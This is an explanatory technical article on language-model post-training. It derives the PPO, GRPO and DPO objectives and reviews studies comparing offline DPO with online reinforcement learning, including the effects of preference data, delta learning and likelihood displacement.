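# Online versus offline preference optimisation and the ordering of post-training stages

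## Methods, data sources and training stages

Post-training is the part of a language model's development that follows pretraining. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting network can continue most documents, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce ten more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions. Post-training turns the network into an assistant, usually in stages. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from comparisons between answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. Researchers disagree about how best to carry out the later stages and how much their order matters.

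Both disagreements trace back to InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three training steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers ran PPO, a reinforcement learning method, against the reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. This procedure is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors preferred the largest resulting model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original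 with 175 billion.

### From example answers to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It does so one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

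Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation step. For each example answer, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which raises the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, offers a useful way to place SFT among the other methods. Each of them adjusts the log-probabilities of tokens in some set of answers, and each multiplies every adjustment by a weight. In SFT that weight is always 1. SFT therefore has no means of marking an answer as bad, or as slightly better than another. The remaining methods allow unequal and negative weights, and they differ in who wrote the answers.

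People can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Ouyang and colleagues collected many pairs at once by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

To get from pairs to scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

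$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 0.5 has a 62% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The model allows for disagreement between judges, which is necessary because the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

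A reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a copy of the SFT model whose final layer puts out a single number instead of a distribution over tokens. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the observed choices,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. In cross-validation, the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of contractors who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%.

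This loss depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this fact.

### The shared objective

Given a reward, the obvious plan is to train the policy to earn as much of it as possible. The difficulty is that a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, and a policy under strong pressure will find strange answers with undeservedly high scores. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

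$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model can be trusted. It also preserves variety, because without it the policy could collapse onto one high-scoring answer per prompt.

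PPO and DPO both start from this objective, which averages over the policy's own answers. Because those answers consist of discrete tokens, ordinary differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. PPO instead generates answers and estimates the gradient from their scores. DPO first solves the maximisation analytically, then trains the policy with a loss derived from the solution.

### One PPO update, and what GRPO changes

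*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. One round of PPO training for a language model goes as follows.

1. The training program stores a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and draws a batch of prompts. The copy generates an answer to each, and the program records the probability of every token.
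2. The reward model scores each finished answer. This score normally arrives only at the last token. At every token the program also subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that token, so the KL penalty acts as a running charge.
3. A further network, the value function $V$, predicts how much reward is still to come after each token. Comparing that prediction with what actually follows gives the advantage $A_t$, which is positive if the token led to a better result than expected. The basic ingredient is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text so far and $\gamma$ discounts later reward. The advantage is a weighted sum of this quantity over the present and later tokens.
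4. The program raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, by maximising the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

5. After several passes over the batch, which also correct the value function's predictions, the program discards the answers and starts again with the updated policy.

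The clipping in step 4 limits the updates. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy gave a token probability 0.10. The objective stops improving once the probability rises to 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 if it is negative. If an update pushes the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so clipping does not weaken the correction. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy earned 0 and the best run earned 1. The average score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

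Clipping discourages large changes from the copy of the policy that generated the current batch, which is only a few updates old. The KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model over the whole run.

This method is complex to run because the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function must all be available during training. The value function is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well because a score given only at the end of a response provides little information about the value of any token in the middle.

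GRPO removes the value function. For each prompt, the old policy generates a group of answers, 64 of them in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and the group itself provides the standard of comparison:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives this advantage. Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no reward signal. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from each token's reward. Some later implementations drop the division by the standard deviation or by answer length.

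### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the shared objective has an exact solution, and that this solution makes a separate reward model unnecessary. For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers from $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

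$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

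The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimise the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies one answer's odds against another by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

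This formula alone is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100}$ answers of just 100 tokens. But the formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards with the same value, and the subtraction removes it. (Answers to two different prompts would have two different constants, and nothing would cancel.) Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the trainable one and taking the negative logarithm, as for the reward model, gives the DPO loss:

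$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Here $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer $y$, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The formula is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by $\beta\,\ell_\theta(y)$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

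Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the paper's default, and that partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected answer about a twentieth. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.62$, or 0.47. Before the first update, the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Large shifts in the probability of whole answers therefore change the loss fairly modestly.

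The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer would now be less probable than at the start of training.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with both changes weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. In the example, this weight has fallen from 0.050 at the start to 0.038. The weight is larger when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

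Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no sampling, value function or separate reward model during training. It uses only the probabilities that the model being trained and a reference model assign to two stored answers. Its equivalence to reinforcement learning from human feedback requires that the reference model give every answer a probability above zero and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The equivalence also concerns exact optima, and Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that it can fail when a dataset covers only some of the possible answers.

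### When the data are collected, and whose answers they are

The DPO loss has no term for where the two answers came from, so the loss and the data can be chosen separately. Published comparisons often change both at once, and the terminology makes this easy to miss.

"Offline" and "online" describe when the training data is collected. Offline training uses answers and labels collected before training begins. In online training, the current policy generates answers during training and a judge labels them immediately. "On-policy" and "off-policy" describe where the answers come from. On-policy answers come from the model being trained or a very recent copy of it, while off-policy answers come from any other source.

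Offline data can be on-policy or off-policy, as the standard DPO procedure shows. A team samples two answers per prompt from its SFT model, people label them, and training begins. The data are offline, but they are on-policy at the first update because the policy is still the SFT model. They gradually become off-policy as training changes the policy. A public dataset is off-policy from the start if its answers come from another source. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic, with answers from a language model they could not identify. To reduce the mismatch, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference model.

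Online training always uses on-policy data, but offline training can use it too. *DeepSeekMath* merges the two distinctions by defining online sampling as drawing answers from the policy in training and offline sampling as drawing them from the initial SFT model. These definitions don't cover datasets written by an unrelated model, although much offline DPO uses such data.

Online methods do not necessarily use new human judgements. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT involved answers from SFT models, and during PPO the reward model scored answers in place of the contractors. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO and related methods address the same problem as PPO-based RLHF with the same data. A developer can use one set of human comparisons to train a model directly with DPO, or to train a reward model that then scores new answers. PPO adds these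 new answers and any errors the reward model makes in scoring them.

Offline and online training are two ends of a continuous range. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range with a single number, the synchronisation interval $s$. The system keeps one copy of the model for generating answers and another for training, and it overwrites the generating copy with the trained one after every $s$ updates. A smaller $s$ therefore brings training closer to fully online. The paper's runs on chat prompts lasted 1,500 updates, so an interval of 1,500 or more would make them fully offline.

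| Interval | Name | Source of the answers | Synchronisations in 1,500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | online | the current policy | 1,500 |
| $s = 10$ | semi-online | a copy at most nine updates old | 150 |
| $s = \infty$ | offline | the starting model | one, before training |

In iterative DPO, a developer trains on a whole dataset, regenerates all the answers and trains again, which corresponds to a large but finite $s$. A longer interval lets the system generate and score all the answers for that interval in parallel, without waiting for the trainer.

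Unlike PPO, DPO accepts any value of $s$. PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for answers that are a few updates old, but clipping limits the correction, so in practice developers synchronise after a handful of updates. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at $s = 1$, reasoning that the proof behind PPO's correction assumes an advantage for each token, whereas GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer.

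The interval $s$ determines only how often the generating copy of the model is updated. Developers must also decide whether to update the reference model and whether to retrain the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in their chat runs but updated it in most of their DPO runs on mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* includes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference model each round and continues to train the reward model on new samples, mixing in 10% of older data. Experiments with the same $s$ can therefore differ in ways that affect the outcome.

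### Verifiable rewards and the two questions

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. The check may compare a final number with a known solution or run code against tests. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the acronym to the paper on Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024.

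Lanchantin and colleagues checked answers with software that recognises 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. They removed problems that ask for a proof, which answer matching cannot assess, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. The resulting reward does not depend on anyone's taste, but it works only for tasks with a checkable result and cannot measure, for example, whether a condolence letter is tactful.

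Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) specifies where the reward comes from, but not how the policy learns from it. It is usually used with PPO or GRPO, but the same check can produce preference pairs for DPO by pairing an answer that passed with one that failed. A comparison between DPO and RLVR may therefore reflect differences in the loss, how recently the answers were sampled, or the source of the labels, and a fair test has to hold two of these fixed.

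The first question is whether a model should learn from comparisons using a fixed dataset (offline DPO), fresh judgements of its own answers (iterative or online DPO), or PPO-style reinforcement learning. The second is whether the order of the training stages changes the final model's abilities, values, safety and robustness. Developers have rearranged, repeated and split the InstructGPT sequence many times since 2022, so the order is still an open choice.

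The order of stages probably matters, because each stage starts from the previous stage's policy and usually uses it as the reference model too. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that an earlier stage has made extremely rare needs a very large reward to become likely again. Later stages can also damage abilities the model already had. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered their models' scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the PPO stage.

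## The case for offline DPO

DPO and reward-based training share an objective and, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that DPO loses no generality by expressing the reward through the policy. For every reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that matches it up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant does not affect the optimal policy. A flexible enough DPO policy can therefore fit any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit. If both methods reach the same policy, the choice between them depends on the resources each requires and how reliably each reaches it.

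### Memory, cost and inspection

PPO needs four networks during training and DPO needs two. If each network has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, its weights take up 16 GB, so PPO must hold 64 GB of weights and DPO 32 GB. The difference in total memory is larger, because a network in training takes up several times the memory of its weights, and PPO trains both the policy and the value function, while DPO trains only the policy. Since DPO's stored answers never change, a developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, save them and remove that model from memory.

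DPO also avoids generation, which is slow because a language model generates one token at a time. The network can score all the tokens of a stored answer in a single pass, so DPO can run on much the same software as SFT. Rafailov and colleagues trace part of PPO's instability to the term $\log Z(x)$, which cancels in the DPO loss. PPO has to estimate a related quantity with a value function or another baseline, and without a good estimate its gradients vary widely from batch to batch.

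With a fixed dataset, people can also read the answers and remove mislabelled or dangerous ones before the model learns from them. They can publish the data so that another team can repeat the run. In online training, nobody can read the answers in advance, and a small difference early in the run changes the answers that follow.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with at most 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the preference labels and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved the most reward at every level of divergence. PPO did worse even when it received the classifier's scores directly.

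The second task was summarising Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time, although two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

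For dialogue, "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" had no working PPO model to compare DPO against. A publicly available PPO model did no better than Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model that the paper fine-tuned for dialogue. As a rough substitute, the paper used "best of 128", which samples 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO matched its performance with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer.

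These results help explain DPO's appeal, but they are weak evidence about current practice. The models were small, and the PPO baselines may have been poor. Xu and colleagues later got much better results from PPO by tuning it more carefully.

Later evidence also weakens the claim that DPO needs almost no tuning. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used roughly 86,000 GPU hours to train Phi-3 Medium with many settings of three offline losses: standard DPO, length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, and SimPO, which also averages over length but drops the reference model. At their best settings, the three scored within about 0.05 points of one another on a reward model's scale, but DPO's results worsened more at other settings. Its win rate against SimPO was 47.5% when both used their best settings, but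 44.3% when both were at the 75th percentile of their runs. Many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model. Length normalisation made good settings easier to find and shortened answers by 16%.

### Which pairs teach the most

If well-tuned losses give similar results, the data may deserve more attention than the algorithm. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) held the loss fixed and varied the preference pairs. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had only had imitation training. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and used a reward model to rank each set from best to worst. They then ran DPO on different pairings of the ranked answers.

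| Chosen / rejected answers | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| high / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 79.5 |
| best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 79.0 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures a win rate for open-ended answers, judged by a language model and corrected for length. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Improving the chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 10 points, while changing the rejected answers made a difference of about 3 points. The effects on MMLU and GSM8K were much smaller.

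Improving the chosen answer also widens its quality gap to the worst one, so the table does not show the separate effects of these two factors. Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate them. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, whereas keeping the chosen answers and using worse rejected ones added only 0.8 to 1.4.

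They also tried mixing in rejected answers sampled from the model. When the chosen answers were good, a 10% share raised AlpacaEval from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, though truthfulness scores fell by about two points. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen answers were poor, AlpacaEval rose by less than two points. The gain of nearly five points supports using on-policy data, but a developer can sample such answers before training begins and still have a fixed dataset.

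Refreshing the rejected answers throughout training helped less. Pan and colleagues kept the best chosen answers fixed and drew every rejected answer from the current policy. They showed that for small $\beta$, this procedure is close to SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. It scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, against 35.8 for plain SFT and 36.5 for the offline best/worst pairs, but the offline pairs did better on the other four benchmarks. The experiment did not test refreshing both answers, which online DPO normally does.

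### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers largely set the limit on what DPO can achieve. Their own formula for the optimal policy suggests a more complicated picture. Suppose that for a given prompt the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the dataset contains "$a$ beats $b$" in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ and "$b$ beats $a$" in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the predicted preference matches these proportions, which requires

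$$\beta\,[\ell_\theta(a)-\ell_\theta(b)] = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

It follows that

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers from the reference model, the result is $\pi_w$, so the policy can only match the chosen answers. But developers usually set $\beta$ near 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, its odds relative to an answer equally common in both then rise by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. DPO amplifies the differences between chosen and rejected answers, so in principle the policy can produce better answers than the chosen ones.

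*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO can push a model past both answers in a preference pair. In a deliberately trivial test, the starting model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs brought it down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the answers, which is encouraging when the preferred answer is more accurate but less so when it only has more headings.

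Geng and colleagues tested this in practice by replacing the preference data of Tülu 3. The original recipe collects answers to 271,000 prompts, many of them from models with around 70 billion parameters, and uses GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. The replacement used no judge and always preferred an answer from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to one from the 1.5-billion version. GPT-4o would have given the same label in 80.5% of cases. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks, and DPO raised that average to 63.4 with the new pairs and 63.0 with the original data. The Allen Institute for AI later used this method, called delta learning, in Olmo 3 before reinforcement learning.

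The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, though described as "weak", had about the same average score as the Tülu model and solved 63.1% of problems on the MATH benchmark, against Tülu's 31.2%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using answers from a model that was better at mathematics. The GSM8K results are harder to explain this way, because Qwen's 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion models solved only 66.2% and 39.2% of those problems, yet DPO on their answers raised the Tülu model from 76.0% to 79.8%.

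Geng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple linear classifier. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a worse teacher's, and on average the update points along the difference between the teachers' normalised weight vectors. The better teacher's vector is more closely aligned with the true weight vector, so this difference points partly towards the true vector even if both teachers are poor. The teachers' errors also affect the update, but in high dimensions they rarely align with the student's own errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The result requires stopping training at the right time, and a language model is much more complicated than a linear classifier.

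This can be partly reconciled with the finding that chosen answers matter most. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the student's own, and had little effect on the average score after that. A plateau would explain why Pan and colleagues gained so little from widening the gap. The remaining disagreement may be partly about benchmarks. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval, where models trained on Geng and colleagues' three main datasets also scored very differently, from 15.8 to 36.1. Their MMLU scores ranged only from 67.4 to 69.4. The source of the chosen answers seems to affect style and general helpfulness more than knowledge.

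### A test on research agents

Offline training should be weakest for agents, because each action changes what the model sees next. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (*OffSeeker*, 2026) tried it on deep research, where a model searches the web over many turns before answering. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 33,000 successful search records from stronger models. The resulting SFT model then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. They then ran a single round of offline DPO on these pairs, which were on-policy at the start because the SFT model had generated them.

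| Agent | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| OffSeeker-8B | SFT, offline DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| WebExplorer-8B | includes online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| WebSailor-32B | includes online RL | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | SFT, online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

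DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The final model is competitive with WebSailor-32B, which is four times its size. However, WebExplorer, which is the same size as OffSeeker and was trained with reinforcement learning, beat it on three of the six benchmarks. On BrowseComp-ZH, online training raised WebSailor-v2's score by 15.8 points, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2.4. Reinforcement learning did not always help, as DeepDive-9B's score on that benchmark fell from 15.7 to 15.1. These agents differ in their base models and data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

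The cost difference is clearer. When Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent, 50 steps used about $350 of web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. They estimate that searches for the full online runs cost more than $2,900 for WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for DeepDive. OffSeeker's training used no searches beyond those needed to collect its data, and a team pays for those once and can reuse the records in every later run.

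### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The main objection from within the offline camp is that the DPO loss can fall while both the chosen and the rejected answer become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The DPO loss does not control which other answers gain that probability. Often a paraphrase gains it, which does no harm. But when Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

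This happens because of how the network represents tokens. It scores each possible next token by comparing that token's vector with a hidden state, and DPO moves the hidden state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose that the chosen token "No" is $(-1, 0)$, the rejected token "Never" is $(-1.2, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(1, 0)$, where the first number represents agreement and the second emphasis. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(0.2, -1)$. Adding this to the hidden state changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, that of "No" by −0.2 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both because the subtraction removes the meaning that "No" and "Never" share. DPO also adjusts the token vectors, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

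For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score that predicts the problem:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers. They trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. Counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict this.

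The consequences can be serious for safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were already refusals, so DPO was penalising one refusal in favour of another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Since the answers came from the model itself, on-policy data do not necessarily prevent this problem. They may even make it more likely, because a model with well-established behaviour tends to produce similar answers.

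Razin and colleagues compared three remedies, all compatible with a fixed dataset. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Using pairs drawn from a varied set of models and labelled by people also avoided displacement. Filtering needs only one pass over the data before training, but it discards most of the data, because the refusal rate fell again once they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. Training can also fail when the two answers are dissimilar. In the delta learning experiments, preferring Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model over its 32-billion or 14-billion model made the student worse, and both answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing answers that were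 much better than the student's own.

Developers can also replace the DPO loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO changes a model even on prompts where the model already reflects human preferences. If people prefer one answer 60% of the time and the reference model already produces the two answers in a 60:40 ratio, exact DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ moves the ratio to about 99:1. Exact reward-based training has the same optimum, so this is not a reason to prefer PPO. Hu and colleagues propose an alternative loss, EXPO, that leaves such a model unchanged. In their test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one version of EXPO scored 20.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, against 16.7 for DPO. They argue that most studies favouring online training have tested only DPO and its close relatives, and that a better offline loss could change the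 result.

Even with a better loss, offline training would still depend on what the dataset contains. Pan and colleagues proved, under simplified assumptions, that DPO does not change the probability of answers missing from the data. Real networks share parameters between answers, so training does change the probabilities of missing answers, as it did for "Yes". But offline training cannot score these answers, so it cannot deliberately promote a good one or correct a bad one that has become more likely.

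## The case for PPO-style reinforcement learning

PPO generates new answers throughout training and a reward model scores each one, so it can evaluate answers that are missing from the preference data. It can also learn from prompts that have no human comparisons. The case for PPO is that these two abilities are worth the extra memory, computation and tuning.

The best-known statement of this case is a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. At the time, ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO, while models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks. Xu and colleagues asked whether DPO was the better method or PPO only needed better settings. They argued against DPO on theoretical grounds, proposed improvements to PPO, and compared the two on dialogue and code.

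### What the DPO loss leaves undecided

The theoretical argument compares the exact solutions of PPO and DPO on the same preference data. A PPO solution is a policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty for some reward model that fits the data as well as possible. A DPO solution is a policy that minimises the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues proved that every PPO solution is also a DPO solution, but some DPO solutions are not PPO solutions.

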